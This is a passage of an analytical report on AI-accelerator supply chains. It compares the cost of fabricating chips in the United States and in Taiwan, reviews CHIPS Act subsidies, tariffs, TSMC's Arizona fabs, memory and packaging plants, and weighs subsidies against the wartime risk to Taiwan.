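Micron is headquartered in the United States but makes most of its advanced DRAM in Taiwan and Japan, so it would be much less help than one might expect. Its new fab in Idaho is not due to produce its first wafers until 2027. Until that fab or others are making HBM in volume, a war that reached Taiwan, Japan and South Korea would stop nearly all HBM production outside China, even if Intel and TSMC could still make logic dies in the United States.

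An attack on Japan could stop exports by closing ports or damaging the power grid, even if it hit no chemical plants. The 2011 earthquake damaged or closed two plants that made about a quarter of the world's silicon wafers, by one estimate at the time. Chipmakers had stocks and could turn to suppliers elsewhere. In a long war, they would need second sources for photoresist and other Japanese materials. Some of these sources already exist in Europe and the United States, but on a much smaller scale.

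Memory is the most important part to stockpile against a wider war. If components make up a quarter of a $40,000 accelerator's price, as assumed earlier, its HBM costs about $6,300. Enough HBM for 14,000 accelerators would cost around $88 million, and enough for 200,000 about $1.3 billion, before any markup for the 2026 shortage. The government would also need a packaging line outside the war zone that was already qualified for the matching accelerator, because there would be no time to qualify one once the fighting began.

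## What does fabrication at home cost, and what has been built?

The safest place for such a packaging line would be at home, next to a fab that makes the logic dies. TSMC announced its first advanced American fab in 2020, and Washington has since used grants, tax credits and tariffs to attract more fabs. The usual objection is cost, but estimates of the added cost of making a wafer in the United States rather than Taiwan range from under 10 percent to about 140 percent.

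### Where the extra cost comes from

McKinsey Global Institute compares similar fabs in several countries by levelized cost, which is the average cost of a wafer over the fab's life, including construction. Each modeled fab makes 400,000 wafers a year at 28 nm, a much older node than accelerators use.

| Part of the cost | Share in Taiwan | How the United States differs | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
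| Equipment | About 35% | Similar prices | Little |
| Wafers, chemicals and gases | 25% | Similar prices | Little |
| Construction | 10 to 15% | At least twice as expensive | 30 to 40% of the gap |
| Energy and utilities | 10 to 15% | Power costs 40% less | Narrows the gap |
| Labor | Under 10% | Higher wages, less output per hour | About 50% of the gap |
| Maintenance | Most of the rest | Probably higher, because of wages | Part of the rest |

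Machines and materials are the largest costs, but they hardly affect the cost difference between American and Taiwanese fabs because the same few suppliers sell to everyone. Higher American wages account for roughly three quarters of the difference in labor costs, and Taiwanese workers' higher output per hour and longer hours account for the rest. Taiwanese fabs usually start production 12 to 16 months after construction begins. American fabs take about 24 months, so their owners wait longer for revenue.

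These figures imply a total gap of very roughly 25 to 50 percent before subsidies. Construction makes up 10 to 15 percent of the cost, so doubling it adds 10 to 15 percent, and that increase accounts for 30 to 40 percent of the gap.

Labor matters less at leading-edge fabs because they are more automated and their machines cost far more. Hutcheson, in *The Chip Insider®*, a newsletter from TechInsights, puts labor at less than 2 percent of the cost of a wafer and equipment at well over two thirds. American wages are about three times Taiwan's, according to Tom's Hardware's *Producing wafers at TSMC Arizona is only 10% more expensive*, which would add at most 4 percent to the cost of a wafer. Hutcheson estimates the total cost gap at just under 10 percent.

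That estimate looks low if construction is as expensive as TSMC says. Its finance chief, Wendell Huang, told CNBC in July 2026 that building a fab in the United States costs four to five times as much as in Taiwan, according to TrendForce. TechSpot reports that an executive at Exyte, which builds fabs, said the cost was only about double, and that American fabs take about 38 months from permits to first wafers, compared with 20 for a very large one in Taiwan. Huang knows TSMC's costs better than outsiders do, but TSMC benefits when customers and governments believe that its American fabs are expensive.

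The federal investment tax credit, now 35 percent, covers both buildings and machines. To see what it can offset, suppose a fab costs $20 billion in Taiwan and construction is a quarter of that, about the same share as in McKinsey Global Institute's model.

| Construction cost compared with Taiwan | Cost of the fab in the United States | After a 35% credit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | $25 billion | $16.3 billion |
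| 4 times | $35 billion | $22.8 billion |
| 5 times | $40 billion | $26 billion |

The credit more than covers the extra cost of building in the United States if Exyte is right, but if Huang is right, the fab costs 14 to 30 percent more than in Taiwan even with the credit. Neither comparison includes higher running costs or Taiwan's own tax breaks.

### Why published estimates differ

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing fabs of different ages. In TechInsights' cost model, an American wafer costs more than twice as much as a Taiwanese one. Hutcheson (2025) explains that the estimate of a gap below 10 percent compares two hypothetical fabs of the same size, built at the same time with the same equipment. The larger figure compares Arizona with TSMC's Fab 18 in Tainan, which has already written off much of its early cost.

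Depreciation, the yearly charge for the falling value of buildings and machines, can easily produce a gap that large. In the earlier example of a $20 billion fab making 30,000 wafers a month, it adds about $11,000 to each wafer for five years. The charge ends after that, even though the fab and its wafers are the same.

Scale has a similar effect. Silicon Wire's *TSMC Arizona Turns Profitable* quotes a SemiAnalysis estimate of $16,123 for a 5 nm wafer in the United States and $6,681 for one in Taiwan. According to Wccftech, depreciation per wafer is about four times higher in the United States, partly because the American fab makes fewer wafers. This part of the gap should shrink as TSMC adds fabs in Arizona and the first one ages.

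Other figures are prices rather than costs. Silicon Wire reports that AMD's head, Lisa Su, has put the premium for chips from Arizona at 5 to 20 percent. Xataka On's *The U.S. Wins* mentions an unconfirmed report that TSMC would charge 30 percent more. Prices depend on bargaining as well as cost, and TSMC may choose to spread the expense of its American fabs across all its customers.

| Source | What it compares | Extra cost in the United States |
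|---|---|---|
| Hutcheson | Two new leading-edge fabs | Just under 10% |
| TechInsights' model, in Hutcheson | New Arizona fab and older Taiwanese fab | More than 100% |
| SemiAnalysis, in Silicon Wire | 5 nm wafers | About 140% |
| AMD's chief executive, in Silicon Wire | Prices paid by a customer | 5 to 20% |
| Haver Analytics | Older nodes, after subsidies | About 10% to build, up to 35% to run |

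TSMC's accounts give a partial check. The company expects its overseas fabs to lower its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, by 3 to 4 percentage points over the next several years. On its October 2026 earnings call, Huang put the effect for 2026 at nearly 2 points. Production costs take up about 34 percent of TSMC's revenue. If the new overseas fabs made a tenth of its output and sold it at Taiwanese prices, a loss of 3.5 points would mean their wafers cost about twice as much as Taiwanese ones. If they made a fifth, their wafers would cost about 50 percent more. This is only a rough guide to American costs, because the overseas fabs include Japanese and German ones.

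The lower estimates are more relevant to a government deciding where the next fab should go, because it should be comparing two new fabs. A company choosing where to place this year's order will look at what each fab charges now.

### What a 30 percent premium adds to one accelerator

Even a large premium on wafers adds little to the price of an accelerator. TSMC doesn't publish its prices, but $18,000 is within the range analysts commonly give for a wafer from its 5 nm and 3 nm families. Suppose 40 of the roughly 60 dies that fit on each wafer are good, the same yield as in the earlier example with 0.05 defects per square centimeter. That is enough for 20 accelerators with two logic dies each.

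extra cost per accelerator = 30% × $18,000 / 20 = $270

A 30 percent premium on the example's $900 of logic adds $270, which is less than 0.7 percent of the price of a $40,000 accelerator. A 10 percent premium adds $90, and SemiAnalysis's figure of 140 percent adds $1,260, or about 3 percent of the price. Epoch AI's component shares suggest that the logic costs $1,400 per accelerator, in which case a 30 percent premium adds $420.

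Packaging and memory would probably cost more in the United States too. If components make up a quarter of an accelerator's price and all cost 30 percent more, the accelerator costs $3,000 more to make, or 7.5 percent of its price. Customers were paying record rents for old GPUs in 2026, so this increase would hardly have stopped them from buying.

The cost matters more to TSMC. Its 2026 revenue is on track for about $176 billion, so losing 3 to 4 percentage points of margin would cost it $5 billion to $7 billion a year. Unless TSMC raises prices, its shareholders bear that loss, while much of the security benefit goes to the American public.

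### What a million accelerators would need

A country could supply many accelerators with a fairly small part of one fab. At 20 per wafer, a million accelerators a year take 50,000 wafers, or about 4,200 a month. TSMC uses the word "gigafab" for a cluster that makes more than 100,000 wafers a month (SemiWiki, *World's top chipmaker plans to secure land in Arizona beyond $165bn investment*), so the accelerators would take about 4 percent of a gigafab's output.

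Each accelerator in the example also needs eight stacks of HBM. For the other steps, the example assumes that a CoWoS wafer holds 15 packages, each HBM stack contains 12 memory dies, and a memory wafer yields 400 good dies.

| Part | Needed in a year | Needed in a month | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | 50,000 | 4,200 | 14% of a fab that makes 30,000 a month |
| CoWoS wafers | 67,000 | 5,600 | About 4% of TSMC's expected capacity at the end of 2026 |
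| HBM stacks | 8 million | 670,000 | More than 60% of China's stock before the 2024 controls |
| Memory wafers for the HBM | 240,000 | 20,000 | Two thirds of what CXMT was expected to devote to HBM by late 2026 |

Memory therefore takes almost five times as many wafers as logic. The ratio depends on the assumptions, but a country that built only a logic fab would still have less than half the manufacturing capacity it needed.

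A million accelerators is also far more than most military uses require. A recent two-die accelerator does at least twice as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100, so about 7,000 of them, or 350 wafers, could replace the 14,000 H100s in the high estimate for Maven. A fab that makes 30,000 wafers a month starts 350 in about eight hours. Matching a large Chinese training effort of 200,000 H100-equivalents would take 5,000 wafers, which the same fab starts in about five days.

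As with the Trusted Foundry program, military orders this small could not keep a leading-edge fab busy, so American policy has mainly aimed to attract commercial fabs.

### What Washington has offered

The CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion for grants to manufacturers and created a separate tax credit worth 25 percent of the cost of a new fab. In 2025, Congress raised the credit to 35 percent for plants and machines that enter service after that year. TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs* (2026) puts the cost of a 2 nm fab at $25 billion to $35 billion, so the credit could be worth $9 billion to $12 billion per fab, much more than the grants for most projects.

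| Company | CHIPS Act grant | Main projects |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | $7.86 billion, since partly exchanged for shares | Fabs in Arizona and Ohio, packaging in New Mexico |
| TSMC | Up to $6.6 billion, plus up to $5 billion in loans | First three Arizona fabs |
| Micron | Over $6 billion | Memory fabs in Idaho and New York |
| Samsung | Up to $4.7 billion | Taylor, Texas |
| SK Hynix | Up to $458 million | HBM packaging in Indiana |
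| Amkor | Up to $407 million | Packaging in Arizona |

Packaging and HBM received little of this money, although American production falls furthest short in those steps. The last two plants in the table together received less than a seventh as much as TSMC.

The credit applies only to projects that begin construction by the end of 2026, a deadline set in the original Act. Companies therefore have a strong reason to break ground early, even on plants they may finish slowly. CSIS's *Securing Full Stack U.S. Leadership in AI* recommended extending the credit to fabs that start construction as late as 2031. It also argued that federal capital should go into domestic fabs because private investors do not account for the risk of losing Taiwan. OpenAI, which would gain from a larger supply of accelerators, funded the research.

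### The government's stake in Intel

In August 2025 the Trump administration took 9.9 percent of Intel in exchange for subsidies the company had already been promised but not yet paid. These were $5.7 billion in CHIPS Act grants and $3.2 billion for the Secure Enclave program. The deal also released Intel from some of the original conditions.

The government took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. It also received the right to buy another 5 percent of Intel at $20 a share if the company gives up majority ownership of its foundry business. That right discourages Intel from selling its fabs, the only leading-edge fabs under American ownership.

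The government's stake in Intel does little by itself for a war reserve, because it doesn't reserve any wafers or move an Nvidia design to Intel's process. It might help indirectly if customers now believe that Washington won't let the foundry fail. But the government is also a part owner of Intel while it sets tariffs and awards subsidies for Intel's competitors.

Intel put its 18A process into mass production in Arizona in October 2025, so the United States has a fab close to the industry's most advanced. Intel originally planned to open a fab in Ohio in 2025 as well, but early that year it postponed the opening to 2030 or 2031.

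### Tariffs and the Taiwan deal

Tariffs on imported chips make American chips more competitive, but tariffs on imported machines and materials can cancel that advantage by making American fabs more expensive. Hutcheson showed how this could happen under the tariffs that President Trump announced in April 2025. They would have raised the cost of importing one of ASML's newest EUV machines from $500 million to $604 million. With tariffs on all the other inputs too, Hutcheson expected the extra cost of an American wafer to approach 25 percent, the same rate that Trump was threatening to put on foreign chips, which would have left TSMC with no reason to move. The administration later changed many of the April rates.

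In January 2026 the United States put a 25 percent tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips but exempted those for American data centers. The exemption covered most accelerators, so the tariff gave their buyers little new reason to choose an American fab.

The same month, the United States and Taiwan agreed to a trade deal that capped the general tariff on Taiwanese goods at 15 percent and tied relief from chip tariffs to investment. While a Taiwanese company builds a fab in the United States, it may import 2.5 times the planned capacity without paying the special chip tariffs. A company building a fab for 30,000 wafers a month could import the output of 75,000. After the fab opens, the allowance falls to 1.5 times.

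In return, Taiwanese companies are to invest $250 billion, and Taiwan is to support another $250 billion, partly through credit guarantees. *TSMC's Arizona Plants Make Cutting-Edge Chips for Apple, Nvidia* (2026) notes that the first $250 billion includes $100 billion that TSMC had already pledged in 2025. HotHardware's *TSMC May Build 12 Arizona Chip Fabs And 4 Packaging Plants* attributes the whole amount to TSMC, but the deal covers many companies and includes energy and AI as well as chips.

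### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC has the largest project by far. Its planned investment has grown from $12 billion to $265 billion, according to the company's page about the site. The total reached $65 billion under President Biden, $165 billion in March 2025 and $265 billion in July 2026.

TSMC's planned Arizona expansion has no fixed schedule. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), C. C. Wei told an analyst that the timing of the new capacity would depend on the market and that the latest $100 billion would probably pay for four or more plants. NIST (2026), part of the Commerce Department, counts 12 facilities in all. IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026) lists them as ten fabs and two packaging plants, plus a research center.

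| Part of the site | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Fab 1, 4 nm | In volume production since late 2024 |
| Fab 2, 3 nm | Building complete; production due in the third quarter of 2027 |
| Fab 3, 2 nm | Machines due to arrive from September 2027 |
| Fab 4, 2 nm family | Site preparation under way by July 2026 |
| Fifth phase | Ground broken on December 4, 2026 |
| First packaging plant | Under construction; due by 2029 |

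After six years, one fab is running. The Korea Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (2026) reports that TSMC may also build a $22.6 billion fab in Brazos County, Texas, if it gets a property tax reduction. TSMC is also discussing the use of part of Terafab, a huge plant that Elon Musk's companies plan in the same state.

The Arizona fab that is running works well. TSMC's American chief said in October 2024 that its early yield was about four percentage points higher than at comparable Taiwanese fabs. Patel, Lee and Koch (2025) point out in the SemiAnalysis report *TSMC Overseas Fabs* that this was a fairly easy test. TSMC had been making 4 nm chips in Taiwan for more than two years, and most of Arizona's first products were dies of around 100 mm², while Nvidia's GPUs in Tainan were close to 800 mm². Kevin Zhang, a TSMC executive, has since said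 that Arizona's yields are similar to Taiwan's.

The fab has also become profitable, after operating losses of about $1.25 billion over four years, according to TrendForce. This compares well with WaferTech, which TSMC opened in Washington State in the 1990s. Patel and colleagues report that WaferTech took four years to stabilize and that its profit margin on the same products stayed 20 to 25 percent below Taiwan's. TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, had that experience in mind when he predicted that American chip subsidies would be "a very expensive exercise in futility".

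Arizona still lacks Taiwan's network of suppliers. A TSMC fab in Taiwan can get almost anything it needs within an hour, but most of its raw-material suppliers have not opened plants in Arizona. TSMC runs its own gas systems in Taiwan but relies on an outside company, Linde, in Phoenix. In 2025 a failure at Linde's plant sent impure gas into the Phoenix fab and ruined wafers. The fab's quarterly profit fell from $140 million to $1.4 million.

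Arizona will also stay behind Taiwan's newest technology. TSMC plans to start making its next generation, A14, in volume in 2028, when the third Arizona fab may only just be producing 2 nm chips. This lag matters commercially, but much less for a war reserve, because accelerators made on a two-year-old node can run the same models. Arizona already makes Nvidia's Blackwell dies.

### Why Arizona's wafers still go to Taiwan

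TSMC still packages those dies in Taiwan. Zhang said in April that the company aims to offer CoWoS in Arizona before 2029 (정, *TSMC “美애리조나에 패키징 공장…2029년 이전 구축*). It has begun construction.

The packaging gap exists partly because TSMC built the fab first. It did so because governments and customers worried most about logic, and one fab didn't produce enough wafers to fill a packaging plant. TSMC considered using its first overseas packaging plant for a newer method that works on large panels instead of round wafers. It returned to CoWoS because Nvidia and AMD wanted so much of it, according to 聯合新聞網's *台積電首揭亞利桑那州先進封裝廠2029啟用 為海外首座先進封裝廠*.

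Amkor, the American packaging company, expects to be earlier, with plans to finish a plant in Arizona by mid-2027 and begin production in early 2028. In June 2026 TSMC and Amkor announced a ten-year agreement under which TSMC will buy packaging and testing from Amkor. The companies promised a "full U.S. supply chain" from silicon to tested devices but gave no volumes.

Amkor's opening may not close the gap for accelerators. 聯合新聞網 expects Amkor to handle a different method, used for Apple's processors. It also expects Amkor and SPIL, a subsidiary of Taiwan's ASE, to help with the last stage of CoWoS, which mounts the assembly on its substrate. TSMC would keep the harder work of joining dies and memory to the interposer. If so, an Nvidia die made in Arizona would still have to go to Taiwan in 2028, and only TSMC's own plant would end the dependence on Taiwan.

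Amkor can do similar packaging without TSMC's process, and an emergency would give Nvidia a strong reason to try it. But a new packaging line usually needs months of testing before a customer trusts it with parts this expensive. The most useful step before a war would be to qualify an accelerator at Amkor, or at Intel's packaging plant in New Mexico, even if TSMC did nearly all the packaging in peacetime.

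Tariffs may bring packaging to the United States sooner. 聯合新聞網 reports that TSMC wants to avoid paying a tariff of at least 15 percent on dies that it packages in Taiwan and ships back. If charged on the finished value of an accelerator, that tariff would far exceed the $270 premium for making the logic in Arizona. Exemptions for data centers could remove much of this incentive.

### Samsung and the memory plants

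Samsung could become the third company, after TSMC and Intel, to offer outside customers a leading-edge fab in the United States. Its first Taylor fab is due to start mass production in 2027, with Tesla as its best-known customer. Samsung had planned to make 4 nm chips there from 2024 but had too few orders, which shows how little a grant can do for a foundry that lacks customers. The AI-driven chip shortage has since brought it enough orders.

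The United States is further from producing memory than logic. Micron's first new fab in Idaho is due to produce wafers in 2027, and its New York site will not until around 2030. Micron has also said it will bring HBM packaging to the United States. But the Idaho fab must first reach good yields on ordinary DRAM and then pass customers' tests for HBM, so large volumes of HBM seem unlikely before 2028.

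SK Hynix plans to start packaging HBM in Indiana in the second half of 2028, stacking memory dies shipped from South Korea. The plant would be useless without those shipments, much as the Arizona fab is now useless without flights to Taiwan. It would add more to a reserve if SK Hynix kept several months' supply of memory dies in Indiana.

If every company keeps to its schedule, an accelerator with logic, memory and packaging all made in the United States could appear around 2029. Taiwanese and South Korean plants would still have most of the capacity. For at least the next two years, the United States can make many of the logic dies it would need in a war but few of the finished accelerators.

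### Japan and Europe

Under one of its two current plans, Japan pays part of the cost of TSMC's fabs in Kumamoto. The second fab will now make 3 nm chips from 2028, though in December 2025 Patel and colleagues still expected it to use a 7 nm-class process. With this change, Japan could produce logic dies for current accelerators with a process TSMC already knows well.

The riskier plan is Rapidus, a company that Toyota, Sony and other Japanese firms founded in 2022 to make 2 nm chips with technology from IBM. It produced working 2 nm transistors on a pilot line in Hokkaido in 2025 and aims for mass production in 2027. By late 2025, the government had promised or planned about ¥2.9 trillion (roughly $19 billion) of support. But Rapidus has never produced chips in volume, and it would have to compete with three companies that have years of experience. TSMC is the safer choice for supply this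 decade, but if Rapidus succeeds, Japan would have a leading-edge foundry under its own control.

In 2023 the European Union aimed to raise its share of the world chip market to 20 percent by 2030. The European Court of Auditors forecast in 2025 that the share would reach only 11.7 percent by then, up from 9.8 percent in 2022. The EU has little money of its own for fabs, so the plan depended on member states and companies. In 2025 Intel canceled a €30 billion project to make leading-edge chips in Magdeburg, Germany.

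TSMC's main new project in Europe, a fab in Dresden, will make 28 to 12 nm chips for cars and industry. Germany is paying about half the cost. McKinsey Global Institute calculates that support on this scale would lower the cost of a 28 nm wafer in Germany from about $4,000 to $3,000, close to Taiwan's level. Even so, the fab will compete with older Asian fabs that have paid off most of their machines. The Dresden fab may protect German carmakers from another shortage, but it can't make logic dies for AI accelerators.

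Fast growth also adds less capacity when it starts from a small base. IDC forecasts reported by SemiMedia show foundry capacity growing by 8.4 percent a year in the United States from 2025 to 2029, 10 percent in Japan, 6.3 percent in Europe and 2.8 percent in Taiwan. Over four years, American capacity would rise by 38 percent and Taiwan's by 12 percent. But if the United States started with 6 percent of the world total and Taiwan with 46 percent, as TrendForce estimated for 2023, Taiwan would still add more than twice as much capacity.

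### The price of full self-sufficiency

None of these programs is meant to achieve self-sufficiency. The best-known estimate, from a 2021 study by Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, is that giving every major region its own complete supply chain would take at least $1 trillion in initial investment and raise chip prices by 35 to 65 percent. The American share of the investment would be $350 billion to $420 billion.

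The cost would be much higher today, because the study assumed 2019 demand, before the AI boom, and fabs have since become more expensive. BCG wrote in 2023 that the economics of fabs had changed materially since its 2020 work. TSMC's planned spending in Arizona alone equals 63 to 76 percent of the study's estimate for the whole American supply chain, and it would still leave the United States dependent on Dutch lithography machines, Japanese chemicals and memory made mostly in South Korea.

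Money alone would not be enough, because no country could quickly reproduce ASML's EUV machines. China is the only country trying to reproduce nearly the whole supply chain, largely because export controls leave it little choice.

### The case for and against subsidies

The best argument for subsidies, already made about clusters, is that if Taiwan's fabs stopped, most of the losses would fall on others than TSMC. Patel and colleagues cite a White House estimate that the shortage of 2021 cost about $240 billion, or 1 percent of American GDP. That is six times the CHIPS Act's manufacturing grants, even though the shortage mostly involved older chips and lasted only months.

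A subsidy for logic also looks cheap beside some other forms of insurance. Making the logic for a million accelerators in the United States would cost an extra $270 million a year, or $270 per accelerator. Keeping 14,000 accelerators in a warehouse would cost $207 million. However, the stored accelerators would be ready to use, while the logic from a fab would still need packaging and memory.

The total bill is harder to defend. If all of TSMC's $265 billion qualified for the 35 percent credit, the government would pay about $132 billion, including the $39 billion in grants. Spread over ten years at 5 percent interest, that is $17 billion a year. Bloomberg estimates that a war would cost the United States 6.7 percent of GDP, or about $2 trillion. With a 3 percent chance of war each year, the expected loss is $60 billion a year. The fabs would have to prevent more than a quarter of that loss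 to justify the subsidy on security grounds alone. This seems unlikely because chips account for only part of the loss, though the true subsidy will be lower if TSMC builds fewer fabs or starts them after the credit expires.

Opponents also doubt that the money changes what companies do. TSMC pledged an additional $200 billion after receiving its CHIPS Act award, and cites demand from American customers as the reason. A company with a 66 percent gross margin and three times as many orders as it can fill might have built some of these fabs anyway. But Patel and colleagues describe foreign governments as the real "customers" for TSMC's overseas fabs, because TSMC would otherwise build where its costs are lowest. Tariff threats probably influenced the company too, at less direct cost to taxpayers.

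If many governments subsidize the same kind of plant, they may also end up with too many. McKinsey Global Institute reports that 22 to 65 nm chips sell for 25 to 30 percent less in China than elsewhere, apparently because subsidized companies there have built so much capacity. Overcapacity is less of a danger for accelerators while demand far exceeds supply, but nobody can predict what the market will be like when a fab started today opens.

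New public money would be better spent on the steps where private investment lags most. Amkor's whole Arizona project is expected to cost about $7 billion and SK Hynix's Indiana plant about $4 billion, compared with $25 billion to $35 billion for one more 2 nm fab. The United States couldn't yet package the dies from another logic fab, but opening a CoWoS line sooner could turn dies it already makes into accelerators.
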